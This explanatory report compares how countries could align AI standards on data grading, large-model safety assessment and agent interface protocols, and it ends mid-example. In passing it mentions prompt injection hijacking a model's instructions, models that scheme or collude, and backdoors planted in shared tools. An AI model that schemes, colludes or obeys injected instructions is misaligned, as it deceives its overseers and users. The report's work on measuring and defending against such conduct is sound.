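# International harmonisation of AI standards for data classification, large-model safety assessment and interface compatibility

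## Technical standards for AI and the ways countries align them

A technical standard is a published specification of how to do, measure or connect something. *Standards at a glance*, an introduction from Britain's AI Standards Hub, uses A4 paper as an example. Many countries have adopted the same ratio of side lengths, one to the square root of two, so a printer made in one country takes paper cut in another. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) specify less tangible things, such as the meaning of a term, the steps of a test or the format of a message between two programs. Harmonisation means bringing different countries' standards close enough that one product, test or label can be used in all of them.

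Governments and companies already write AI standards on three subjects that international agreements could cover. The first is data classification and grading. Classification sorts data by characteristics such as sector, subject or source, while grading ranks it by the harm that leaking, altering or misusing it would cause. The second is the safety assessment of large models, which are general-purpose systems, such as large language models, trained on very large amounts of data. An assessment is a defined set of tests and checks meant to show whether a model's risks are acceptable. The third is interface compatibility, which means common message formats that let models, software tools and agents work together. Agents are AI systems that plan and take actions, usually by calling tools.

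### How a voluntary text becomes binding

Technical standards are voluntary, but they can become binding once policymakers refer to them in regulation, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) explains. The European Union's AI Act states the duties for high-risk AI systems in general terms, and in May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards committees to write the technical detail. A company that follows the resulting "harmonised standards" gains what the International Chamber of Commerce's policy paper *AI governance and standards* (2025) calls a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume the company has met the matching legal duties. A company may choose not to follow the standards, but it must then show in another way that it meets those duties.

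呼, 杨 and colleagues (2025) describe a more direct method in *全球人工智能标准发展报告* (the *Global AI Standards Development Report*), written for the World Internet Conference, which holds a yearly summit in China. In March 2025 four Chinese agencies issued a rule on labelling AI-generated content, together with a mandatory national standard that specifies how to label it.

Buyers can make a standard binding without a law. When a ministry names a standard in its tenders, every firm that wants the work must meet it, including small firms that took no part in drafting it. A private customer can do the same in a contract. ICC urges governments to cite existing standards in their tenders instead of writing their own specifications.

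### Five kinds of standard

Christopher Thomas and Florian Ostmann sorted standards into five kinds by purpose in a 2024 article for UNESCO, and later writers on AI have largely kept these categories. Several of the examples below come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

- Foundational and terminology standards fix the vocabulary. ISO/IEC 22989:2022 defines the basic concepts of AI.
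- Process and management standards set out how an organisation should work. Under ISO/IEC 42001:2023 a company has to show that it can evaluate and reduce risks and that it documents its data, and independent auditors can check this. Their audit is a form of conformity assessment, the testing, inspection or certification that shows a product or organisation meets a standard.
- Measurement standards supply metrics and reference points. ISO/IEC 5259-2:2024 gives measures of data quality.
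- Product testing and performance standards contain test procedures, required results, or both. One example is the Chinese national standard GB/T 45288.2-2025, 国家市场监督管理总局、国家标准化管理委员会's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025), in which China's market regulator and its standards administration set metrics and methods for evaluating how well large models understand and generate content.
- Interface and networking standards let products work together. Nvidia, Arm and Intel published a shared eight-bit number format, FP8, so that AI software could move between their chips.

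These kinds of standards overlap, and sources group them differently. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* combines measurement with product testing, while ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) uses four categories. The most useful grouping for safety assessment is in a paper from a neighbouring field, *State of play and future directions in industrial computer vision AI standards* (2025). It puts measurement and test methods in one class and product requirements in another, which separates how a test is run from the result a product must reach. Two governments can therefore agree on a test method but disagree on the required result.

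Two protocols (agreed rules for the format and order of messages) currently matter most for interface compatibility. AI applications use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect to tools and data, and agents use Agent2Agent (A2A) to find each other and hand over tasks.

Data grading standards combine terminology and process. They must name the levels, define the harm that separates them, and specify who assigns a grade and when to revise it. A laboratory test cannot determine whether a hospital's records belong in the second or third level.

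Of the three areas, safety assessment mixes the most kinds of requirements. It needs metrics, a test procedure and a pass/fail threshold, and in practice it also covers management duties. China's national standard on generative AI safety, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, includes procedures for keeping out of training data any personal information, as well as copyrighted works that the developer lacks permission to use. A country could accept the tests in such a standard but reject its copyright rules.

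The kind of standard affects which countries are likely to agree on it. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groupings of countries by speed, legitimacy and expertise. It assigns standards that express an appetite for risk, such as safety thresholds, to the like-minded signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration (ten countries and the EU). Management standards, such as plans for responding to incidents, could suit a group that includes both the United States and China, and interface standards suit the widest membership. These pairings are a policy brief's judgement, not a finding about past negotiations. The brief's example of an interface standard, shared methods for interpreting models, is also not really an interface. The reasoning is still plausible, because every country gains when systems connect, whereas a shared threshold obliges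 countries to accept the same risk.

### Four ways to align, from strongest to weakest

An electric kettle shows what countries can do with standards that differ.

The strongest option is for every country to adopt an identical text. The same clauses on insulation, cord strength and switching off when the water runs out then apply everywhere, so the manufacturer can design to a single document. Some AI standards are already adopted this way. By June 2025 the European committee for AI standards had published 15 texts, and 呼 and colleagues count 12 of them as adoptions from ISO and IEC. The British national body also issues ISO/IEC 42001 as a British Standard.

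A kettle standard that covers mains voltage can't be identical in Europe and America, because European sockets supply about 230 volts and American ones about 120. Countries can keep a common core on shock and overheating and put voltage and plug shape in national annexes. The manufacturer then makes one body and varies the heating element and cord. Europe is moving towards something similar for AI. In July 2025 the chair of its AI committee said that the committee would work within the framework of international standards while developing others to fit European law.

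Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own rules but accepts the other's test results or certificates, so a product tested in the exporting country does not need a second test in the importing country. For AI, this is still mostly a proposal. A China–ASEAN initiative on data security, for example, combines technical mutual recognition with mutual learning on standards and mutual help between regulators. 呼 and colleagues credit it with advancing 47 common standards in the region.

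The weakest form of alignment is a crosswalk, a table that maps the requirements of one standard onto those of another. The kettle-maker learns that country A's overheating clause matches country B's, and that B's cord test has no counterpart in A. It still has to certify the kettle twice, but it can reuse part of the paperwork. In 2023, Singapore and the United States published a crosswalk between AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Bridging frameworks*, an article on the OECD's AI site, similarly compares HAIP 2.0, a voluntary international reporting framework, with the EU's instruments.

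Stronger forms of alignment remove more duplicate work but are harder to achieve, because an identical text requires agreement on every clause. Countries can also combine the four forms. For example, two countries with identical kettle standards may each still require a domestic test, so the manufacturer also needs mutual recognition to avoid testing twice.

### The bodies that write the standards

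The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC in which national bodies have equal votes. It had published 37 standards by August 2025. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, had published more than 120 AI-related standards by April 2025, many of them on networks and multimedia. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association whose members involved in standards work are disproportionately American. In AI, it is best known for its P7000 series on ethics.

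In Europe, CEN and CENELEC write the standards for the AI Act through a joint committee, JTC 21, while ETSI concentrates on the security of AI systems. China has two central national committees, TC 28/SC 42 for AI and TC 260 for cybersecurity. *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), a summary from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes them as mirrors of the ISO/IEC subcommittees on AI and security, with one Chinese institute running both secretariats. In the US, the government institute NIST publishes voluntary frameworks and prepares early "zero drafts" for standards bodies to take up. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formed by nine countries and the EU, compares test results.

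### Who has proposed what

In official proposals, "interoperability" has two senses. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes technical interoperability, the connection of systems and services, from regulatory interoperability, a deliberate overlap between rules. A United Nations session entitled *Safe, secure and trustworthy AI* dealt with the "interoperability and compatibility" of governance approaches, which is the regulatory sense. Support for regulatory interoperability does not imply support for a common agent protocol.

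China has made the broadest official proposal, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Premier Li Qiang announced the 13-point plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the same day China proposed what became the World AI Cooperation Organization. Point 8 supports dialogue among national standards bodies and the role of ITU, ISO and IEC, with security, industry and ethics as the key areas for technical standards. Point 9 includes regular safety assessment of AI systems used in public services, point 10 calls for a system of risk testing and evaluation, and point 12, on helping developing countries build capacity, mentions "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Point 5 addresses interfaces less specifically, covering shared interface documentation and compatibility between upstream and downstream products in open-source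 software.

The plan does not mention data grading by name. Point 10 includes "categorized and tiered management approaches", but these are for AI risk, and the plan covers data security standards separately. China's July 2026 action plan on AI ethics, summarised in Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), also applies categories and tiers to risk.

The World Internet Conference report followed on 9 November 2025. According to SESEC's *Global AI Standards Development Report Released in China in 2025*, a notice from a European standards project in China, a Chinese government research academy and the International AI Governance Association produced it jointly. Most of the listed contributors are Chinese companies and institutes, though ITU and the British standards body also took part, so the report is closer to an industry position than to an offer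 between governments. 呼 and colleagues argue for common data formats, metadata and programming interfaces, so that a model trained on one platform can use data held on another. They want governments to pursue joint research on data governance, privacy and safety, and they favour wider mutual recognition. Neither this report nor the Action Plan lists the three candidates together.

Outside those two documents, the United States and China both support work on safety assessment. NIST's 2024 plan for global engagement listed shared practices for testing and evaluating AI among the topics that were urgent and ready for standards work. In July 2025, NIST outlined a zero draft on testing, meant to fit with ISO and IEC standards. China has submitted a proposal on the security of large-model inference services, which run trained models for users. *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* (2026), an article in the overseas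 edition of the *People's Daily* (人民日报海外版), describes a threat model that spans inputs, the inference service, outputs and infrastructure. It includes attacks such as prompt injection, in which hostile text hijacks a model's instructions, and leaks of data between customers. This is narrower than a full safety assessment, since a service can resist all these attacks and still run a model with dangerous abilities.

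Countries can agree on the need for testing and still have different purposes. One aim of the White House's action plan, also from July 2025, is to use standards bodies to "counter authoritarian influence", as quoted in ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025).

Companies have led the development of interface standards for AI. Google launched the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol with more than fifty partners, and in 2025 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) still classed the Model Context Protocol (MCP) among ad hoc specifications outside any formal standards organisation.

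The international work closest to data grading is on data quality. China led the drafting of ISO/IEC 5259-4, a process framework for data quality, and a Chinese standards official told 人民日报海外版 that EU bodies had adopted it as a reference for assessing compliance. Quality is separate from sensitivity, so a flawless set of medical records would get the highest quality rating and still need the tightest protection.

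### What misalignment costs

When standards diverge, companies have to repeat work and may not know which rules apply. Faveri and colleagues point to a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and describe firms that are unsure which to follow and which auditors to hire. Daniel Schiff of Purdue University, drawing on an analysis of over 500 AI standards, argues that overlapping demands also harm safety by encouraging superficial compliance, which audits struggle to detect. A deputy director at China's market regulator says Chinese exporters still have considerable trouble with certification abroad. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a Fudan University report, warns that diverging standards can narrow the policy choices of small and medium-sized countries and make cross-border cooperation more expensive for them.

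Some of these sources have a stake in the matter. The International Chamber of Commerce represents businesses that would like fewer national requirements, and Google's philanthropic arm paid for the study by Faveri and colleagues. None of the sources gives a sound estimate of what divergence costs. 呼 and colleagues cite an efficiency gain of more than $1.1 million from interoperable design in Intel's AI chips, but the figure comes from Intel and covers integration work that customers no longer had to repeat, not the cost of two countries testing the same model under different rules.

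## How to judge whether a standard is ready for international agreement

A subject may not be ready for a common standard even when differing national standards cause duplicated testing and paperwork. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) sorts AI topics into three tiers by four criteria: whether experts agree on a well-defined need, whether worldwide involvement would improve the result, whether early delivery matters, and whether the underlying science exists. The energy consumption of AI models falls in the middle tier because people want a standard but researchers haven't settled the metrics. NIST applied these criteria by judgement and called for more rigorous ways to evaluate readiness. Slides by Allocca of NIST propose a "Standardization Readiness Level" with three dimensions: technology, community and market.

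Both schemes mainly test whether experts could write a good standard and whether anyone would use it. A government can still refuse a good standard because adopting it would mean bearing most of the switching costs or revealing secret information. The six questions below also cover these reasons. It is best to divide the subject first into parts that could stand alone, such as a vocabulary, a measurement method and a pass mark, because a "no" on one part rarely rules out the rest.

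### Does each side gain from any common choice?

The word "any" is important because each side gains from its own favourite version. The test is whether each side would also prefer its least favourite version to no agreement. Two small games show why this matters. The numbers are illustrative, and bloc A's benefit is listed first.

In the first game, each bloc has its own protocol and must choose which one to use.

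| | B uses A's protocol | B uses B's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's protocol** | 10, 7 | 3, 3 |
| **A uses B's protocol** | 3, 3 | 7, 10 |

Even the bloc that gives way gets 7, compared with 3 if the standards don't match, so both blocs want agreement and dispute only the terms. In *Global Communications and National Power*, Krasner found this kind of dispute in broadcasting, radio spectrum and telecommunications. Governments disagreed over which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no side can gain without another losing.

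Agreement is still not automatic. If A thinks B will insist on its own protocol with probability q, A's expected payoff is 3q + 10(1 − q) from holding out and 7q + 3(1 − q) from giving way. The two are equal at q = 7/11, so A should give way only if it is more than about 64% sure that B will insist. If both blocs insist exactly that often, they choose the same protocol only 46% of the time and average about 5.5 each, less than the 7 that either would get by conceding when the other insists.

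The blocs can settle the terms with a side payment. If both adopt A's protocol and A pays B 1.5, each ends up with 8.5. They can also split the protocol, taking A's design for one half and B's for the other, if the halves are equally valuable and fit together. But Urpelainen (2009), in *All or Nothing*, argues that national standards often differ too systematically to blend, so a compromise loses much of the gain. In his example, an asset is worth 1 to whoever holds all of it but only 1/4 to each side if they share it equally. Tossing a coin for the whole asset is worth 1/2 to each on average, twice as much as sharing. A coin toss would also work for the protocols, since the loser would get 7 by accepting the result and only 3 by backing out.

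In the second game, keeping national rules gives (5, 5), while a common rule gives (8, 2) if it is A's and (2, 8) if it is B's. The loser would drop from 5 to 2, so it always refuses. A side payment doesn't help, because every outcome adds up to 10 and there is no surplus to share. Under A's rule, B needs at least 3 to make up its loss and A gains only 3, so the best possible deal returns both to 5. If the common rule also saved each bloc 1 in duplicated work, A's version would give (9, 3), and a payment of 3 would leave both with 6. Anyone planning to offer a side payment should therefore first check that the common rule creates a surplus.

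Splitting the subject of an agreement can make a deal possible when payment between the blocs can't. Suppose each bloc's 5 consists of 2 from its test method and 3 from its own pass mark. Sharing a method would raise the 2 to 3 for both. Imposing A's pass mark as well would raise A's 3 to 5 but cut B's from 3 to −1, which gives the original (8, 2). If the blocs share only the method and keep their own pass marks, they get (6, 6). The full package offered no joint gain because the joint loss of 2 on the pass mark cancelled the joint gain of 2 on the method.

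Negotiators can also link two subjects so that each side wins one. If both subjects have the payoffs of the second game, each bloc then gets a total of 10, the same as if both had kept their own rules. Linkage helps only when the sides differ in how much they care about each subject. Urpelainen notes that linkage between two states can't leave either worse off, but that in larger negotiations it can if there is no unanimity rule.

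Negotiators seldom have figures like these, but they can predict a refusal from each side's ranking of the outcomes alone. The size of the gains matters only once someone proposes a payment.

### Is there a settled way to measure?

NIST warns that a standard written before the science is ready may be unhelpful or even "technically incoherent". Two useful checks are whether independent laboratories get about the same number when they measure the same system, and whether that number represents the property it is meant to measure.

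The second check is harder for some properties than for others. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) places measurements of hardware, such as computing use, close to ordinary physical measurement. Measuring whether a model schemes or colludes is closer to psychological testing, in which testers infer a hidden trait from behaviour. Two laboratories can agree on a score for such a trait and both be wrong about what it means.

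Where no single test is ready, countries may still agree on how to design tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method by which organisations build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. A shared method is easier to agree on than a shared test, but it achieves less, because two organisations can follow it and still produce scores that are not comparable.

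### Can the technical part be separated from national values and security?

A standard can combine a neutral calculation with a threshold that reflects one country's rules. Under the American four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate may point to discrimination if it is below 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. If an employer hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants, the ratio is 70%, which is below the threshold. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) reports one expert's view that a standard following this rule would be illegal to deploy in the United Kingdom. Countries could agree on the formula for the ratio and leave the threshold to national law.

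Standards bodies often separate test procedures from acceptable performance levels by default. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) finds that European standards work typically avoids hard normative questions, and that international standards on software testing give more guidance on procedure than on acceptable performance. Someone else then has to choose the acceptable level, and an international agreement should specify who.

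Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, explain that ISO and IEC define consensus as the absence of sustained opposition, and that committees can overrule objections that have no technical basis. A delegation with a moral or security objection therefore has an incentive to present it as a technical one. If a dispute continues after every technical point has been answered, the underlying objection may not be technical.

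*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four security risks. Joint work can advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor. Writing down practices that every side already knows carries little of the first three risks. The paper rates codified practices and research on verification as easier for rivals to cooperate on than shared infrastructure and evaluations. This ranking is for cooperation on safety research, so it is only a starting point for standards, whose risk depends on how much detail they require.

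### How much is already built on rival versions?

Countries with the same household voltage still use different plugs. A common plug would help because some designs are less safe than others and the differences obstruct trade. According to Büthe and Mattli, countries haven't adopted one because the change would require hundreds of millions of adapters and, in many countries, eventually replacing every outlet. Engineers have found no design that fits more than a few countries' outlets and is at least as safe as the current ones.

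In the first game, switching costs can lead the side that would give up its protocol to refuse an agreement. If adopting A's protocol costs B 5, B is left with 2, less than the 3 it gets from a mismatch. But even after that cost, the two sides together get 12 from a common protocol, compared with 6 from a mismatch. A can therefore secure B's agreement by paying it 4, which leaves each with 6.

The count should include laws and official routines as well as equipment. Urpelainen studied talks on chemical testing at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), where the United States first raised the subject in 1977. Governments made substantial progress on accepting each other's test data. They made little progress on the notifications that companies must file before making or selling a chemical, because incompatible national systems were already entrenched. A strict law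 on business secrets, for instance, can block any agreement that requires governments to share companies' data.

### Can compliance be checked without secrets?

How much checking a standard needs depends on the kind of problem it addresses. Abbott and Snidal, in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, distinguish coordination problems from prisoner's dilemmas. In a coordination problem such as the protocol game, a bloc that departs from the agreement mostly hurts itself, and others can detect the departure because messages fail. In a prisoner's dilemma, such as limiting pollution, each side does best by breaking the rule while the other keeps it, so agreement depends on inspection.

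An inspection can be limited to checking a specific claim. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish open-ended assessment, such as finding out what data a model was trained on, from verification, such as checking whether it was trained on a particular dataset. Verification usually reveals less information, though inspectors who visit a data centre to count chips may also learn about its security systems.

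A standard could fix in advance what an inspector may see, as the Open Skies Treaty does in arms control. The treaty lets countries make unarmed observation flights over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a preset resolution. The observed country may inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply its own. The tools used for checking also need protection, since a partner could build into them a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

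### Does the subject change more slowly than the drafting?

ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, according to Roberts and Ziosi. Preparatory work takes additional time. For example, NIST announced its "zero drafts" project in March 2025 and released an initial public draft on AI documentation sixteen months later, in July 2026.

The order in which a committee drafts a standard matters as much as how long the drafting takes. According to Büthe and Mattli, ISO and IEC committees decide a standard's scope and principles before its details, and can't reopen settled points unless a later stage rejects the draft outright. If the technology changes in the second year, the committee can adjust the details but must keep the scope it chose in the first. Such a change usually does less damage to definitions and reporting formats than to a list of tests.

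### Who should write the fast-moving parts

Roberts and Ziosi propose a division of labour. They interviewed 50 people who write, use or compete with formal standards, using bias in large language models as a case study. The interviewees said formal standards bodies had strong reputations and robust procedures, but saw four weaknesses: low adoption, unequal participation, difficulty with value-laden subjects, and slowness.

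Roberts and Ziosi base their proposal on a distinction between standards, which guide rules and processes, and specifications, which set detailed technical requirements. A shipping container needs only a standard that gives its dimensions and required performance. Advanced AI needs specifications as well, because test methods change quickly and some properties appear only in use. Under the proposal, ISO and similar bodies would cover settled, "trailing-edge" problems at a higher level, mainly through process and management standards. Industry consortia and government AI safety institutes would write the "leading-edge" specifications. For example, a formal standard might set out the steps of an evaluation, and a benchmark from the consortium MLCommons could supply one of the tests.

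They considered two alternatives. First, newer organisations could replace the formal bodies altogether, as happened with the internet, where the Internet Engineering Task Force prevailed over ISO. But companies had their own reasons to make networks connect, whereas safety standards need outside pressure, which the formal bodies can supply through their ties to governments and certification. Second, the formal bodies could use their fast-track procedures more often, but this would weaken scrutiny and still be slower than a consortium.

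Other work supports the layered design. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) concludes that Europe's current and planned robustness standards are too general for the AI Act and should link to more detailed specifications. ICC also wants practical guides to come from community projects outside the formal process. However, the Oxford conclusion is broader than its evidence, which comes from a single case. Roberts and Ziosi say they did not choose the case to be representative, and an ISO research grant paid for the work.

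The most serious objection is that by the time a subject has settled, countries have built rival versions of it. Urpelainen argues that governments should coordinate while national rules are still new, which he calls "preventive care". Rules are easy to adjust at that stage, and compatible rules then become entrenched, as incompatible ones otherwise would. Under the Oxford proposal, consortia and a few governments' institutes would write the early specifications, and most countries would join the negotiation only after others had built on them. Participation in formal bodies is also unequal, but each member country at least has a vote.

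The proposal is weakest for standards that connect systems, because Roberts and Ziosi assumed comparatively little demand for these in AI. But an AI Agent Standards Initiative began in the United States in February 2026, and Schlenoff noted in a slide presentation that no consensus standards for agents yet existed. Where companies need their systems to connect, the internet precedent applies after all, and newer bodies may displace the formal ones.

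Early agreement risks fixing a bad measurement in place, and Urpelainen's main evidence comes from one industry. It is best to agree early on whatever is easy to revise, above all definitions and methods of measurement, and to set pass marks only once the measurements have proved reliable. Faveri and colleagues also recommend early standards for definitions and measurement, partly based on evidence from nanomaterials.

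### Worksheet

Each side fills in one copy for every part of the subject, then compares its answers with the other side's.

| Question | Evidence to collect | Answer and evidence | If the answer is unfavourable: split, pay, narrow or wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does each side gain from any common choice? | Each side's ranking of its own version, the rival version and no agreement | | |
| 2. Is there a settled way to measure? | Repeat results from independent laboratories; proof that the score reflects the property | | |
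| 3. Can the technical part be separated from national values and security? | Clauses that set an acceptable level, depend on national law or require sensitive detail | | |
| 4. How much is already built on rival versions? | Equipment, software, laws and official routines that would have to change, and who would pay | | |
| 5. Can compliance be checked without secrets? | What a party could gain by cheating; the least an inspector must see | | |
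| 6. Does the subject change more slowly than the drafting? | Date of the last major change; expected drafting time; clauses that could be revised separately | | |

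## Aligning data classification and grading across countries

China has a national standard for grading data across the civilian economy, GB/T 43697-2024, which took effect on 1 October 2024. The European Union and the United States have no equivalent, although their laws also sort data, using different tests and for different purposes. An international standard on grading could therefore adopt only the parts of the Chinese procedure that are compatible with European and American law.

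GB/T 43697 is voluntary, but it supplies practical detail for China's Data Security Law, which requires a national system for classifying and grading data. The standard excludes state secrets and military data, according to the partial English text in Code of China's *Data security technology — Rules for data classification and grading* (2024).

### From a file to a grade in China

A company first lists its data. It then sorts each set by sector, such as energy, transport or healthcare, and within the sector by a business attribute, as Huld explains in *China Releases Technical Standards Guiding the Classification of “Important” Data*. The attribute can be the department responsible, the stage of a process, the source of the data or the people it describes. A hospital might file its outpatient records under healthcare, then clinical services, then patient data, without ranking them.

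Grading starts from eight factors. The data's domain, group of people, region and importance usually need a qualitative judgement. Precision, scale and coverage are quantities. The eighth factor, depth, mostly matters for derived data, which companies make by aggregating, combining or de-identifying other data. Weekly admission figures, for example, can reveal an outbreak that no single patient's record would show.

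The company then works out who would suffer if someone leaked, altered, destroyed or misused the data, and how badly. There are six possible victims and three degrees of harm, and a table converts each pair into a grade. 广东省卫生经济学会's *健康医疗信息 重要数据识别和管理指南* (2024), a voluntary guide from a health association in Guangdong province, reproduces the table:

| Who or what suffers | Particularly severe harm | Severe harm | General harm |
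|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Core | Core | Important |
| Economic operation | Core | Important | General |
| Social order | Core | Important | General |
| Public interest | Core | Important | General |
| Organisations or individuals | General | General | General |

If different harms give different grades, the data takes the highest one. Suppose a leak of a city's emergency-supply plans would do severe harm to a few firms, general harm to the economy and severe harm to the public interest. The plans would be important data because the harm to the public interest gives that grade, even though the other two harms give lower grades.

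The bottom row matters most for international alignment because harm to the people in a file, however severe, is not enough on its own to raise the file above general data. Under a note to the table, harm to a very large number of people may also count as harm to society, which could raise the grade. China's separate law on personal information still protects patients, and an annex to the standard helps companies divide general data into finer levels.

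Deciding which degree of harm applies is harder. Global Law Office, a Chinese law firm, reproduces a table of descriptions from a draft guide for the financial sector. Harm to the public interest is particularly severe if, for example, public supplies fail for a long time across most of a province and more than 10 million people lose access to public services. Harm to social order is severe if it disrupts daily life across one or more cities. These descriptions rely on Chinese administrative units. Guangdong has more than 120 million inhabitants, far more than any EU member state, so "most of a province" has no obvious European equivalent.

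### Who decides what is important

Annex G of the standard lists factors for recognising important data. According to CISTEC's *中国の推奨性国家標準* (2024), a note from a Japanese centre on trade controls, work on a separate standard for this purpose began in April 2021 and produced three drafts in the first half of 2022, but the guidelines became an annex instead. Linklaters' *China*, a law firm's commentary, counts 17 categories of factor, covering data such as undisclosed information on land and airspace, maps precise enough to help an attacker, and designs of nuclear power plants. The final text added data that may affect the security of AI.

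Two careful graders could read these factors differently, so companies depend on official lists. Under rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued in 2024, data counts as important only if a regulator has explicitly identified it as such, Huld reports. Those lists are still incomplete. 界面新闻's *三部门* (2026) reports that in June 2026 three ministries called for national catalogues in eight sectors, including medicine, cars and seeds. In November the national data standards committee released six drafts for comment, which are listed in 新华网's *6项数据相关国家标准征求意见* (2026). One contains general rules, and the others cover civil aviation, telecommunications, industry, aerospace and geographic information, but not medicine.

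Regional authorities have also made their own lists. Under Shanghai's *数据出境负面清单管理办法（试行）*, the city's regulators organise companies to grade their data, compile the catalogues of important data and file them with a national office. China is still assembling the full list, so it could not yet give a complete one to a foreign negotiator.

### Headcounts in the Chinese financial draft and the American rule

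The draft for financial information services, which CAC released on 24 January 2026, leaves less to judgement. It would cover banks, rating agencies, financial news services and others whose information may influence markets. Linklaters' *China* (2026) explains that the draft sorts data into 66 types and has four grades, because it splits general data into "sensitive" and "ordinary". The draft also sets numerical thresholds for data about users, under which transaction data becomes important above 1 million individuals and core above 100 million. The consultation closed on 23 February 2026, and the thresholds will not be binding unless CAC issues a final text.

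The United States also uses headcounts, but for a narrower purpose. Part 202 of Title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in force since 8 April 2025, limits deals that would give "countries of concern", or companies and people tied to them, access to Americans' sensitive personal data in bulk. These countries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The part was still in the code on 15 July 2026, according to eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*. The table lists the thresholds from the Department of Justice (DOJ) text, *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* (2025), beside the Chinese financial draft's thresholds for important data, where the draft has a similar category.

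| Kind of data | US: bulk above | Chinese financial draft: important above |
|---|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people | – |
| Other "'omic" data, such as systematic analyses of proteins | 1,000 people | – |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people | 100,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices | – |
| Health data | 10,000 people | – |
| Financial data | 10,000 people | 1 million people |
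| Personal identifiers or basic information | 100,000 people | 10 million people |

In all three rows with figures for both countries, the Chinese figure is exactly 100 times the American one. Both governments treat a fingerprint as ten times as sensitive as a bank record, and a bank record as ten times as sensitive as basic identifying details, but they disagree about how many records it takes to endanger the country. Population explains little of the gap, since China has only about four times as many people.

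This could suggest an agreement in which countries share a ranking of data types and each applies its own multiplier, but the evidence is thin. Regulators like round numbers, and the definitions differ. The Chinese "basic information" includes a name with a phone number, which the American rule excludes when no other data accompanies it. The pattern also does not hold for health data. The Guangdong guide sets the threshold for diagnosis and treatment data at 100,000 people, ten times the American figure, and has no minimum for genetic data.

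To check compliance, an American company must add up all the data it has given the same foreign party over the preceding 12 months, rather than look at each file separately. A hospital that gives a Chinese contractor the health data of 6,000 patients in January and of another 6,000 in September crosses the threshold in September, but it wouldn't if the September records went to an unconnected contractor.

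A file that contains more than one kind of data is subject to the lowest threshold for any of them. As the rule is worded, the health records of 8,000 patients alone do not count as bulk data, but adding twenty genomes brings in the genomic threshold of 100, which the 8,000 patients exceed.

### The European categories

EU law classifies data first by whether it relates to an individual. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Article 9 sets out special categories of personal data, which include health, genetic data, religious belief and trade-union membership. Nobody may process these unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the provision of medical care. All data that falls outside the definition of personal data is non-personal, and a separate regulation of 2018 allows it to move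 freely between member states.

Under the GDPR, a diagnosis is special-category data whether the dataset covers one patient or 12,000. The number of patients affects only some of the hospital's duties. For instance, a hospital that processes health data "on a large scale" must assess the impact on patients in advance, but the GDPR sets no numerical threshold for "large scale".

Identifiability matters far more in Europe than in the United States. The GDPR does not cover properly anonymised records, although the European Health Data Space Regulation of 2025 restores some limits on sending them abroad when there is a risk that patients could be re-identified. Under the American DOJ rule, anonymised, pseudonymised and encrypted records all count towards the threshold, because the rule addresses the national security risk of bulk transfers. Healthcare Law Insights contrasts this purpose with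 that of HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which guards against unauthorised disclosure of patients' information.

### What ISO and IEC already offer

Two existing lines of international work come close to grading data but do not do so. ISO/IEC 27001:2022, the main standard for managing information security, includes controls for classifying and labelling information, and ISO/IEC 27002:2022 gives guidance on them. Each organisation chooses its own levels. The guidance includes an example with four levels, ranging from disclosure that does no harm to disclosure that threatens the organisation's survival. These levels are based on harm to the organisation itself. Under the Chinese table, data is graded "general" if the harm would be confined to one organisation, even if it would destroy that organisation, so a company's top-secret file could receive the lowest Chinese grade.

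The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning, including vocabulary, measures, management requirements, a process framework and governance. One of the measures is completeness. If 600 of 12,000 patient records lack a diagnosis, that field is 95% complete, and laboratories in Beijing and Boston will get the same figure. Quality measures pass the readiness test on measurement more easily than anything else in this area, but they do not help with grading data by sensitivity, which is separate from quality.

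### Twelve thousand patient records

Suppose a hospital holds records on 12,000 patients, with names, diagnoses and test results, and has sequenced the genomes of 300 of them. It wants to hire a foreign IT company whose staff would have access to the records. Assume that the patients are local in each case, since the American rule protects only data about US persons, and that the American hospital's contractor is headquartered in China.

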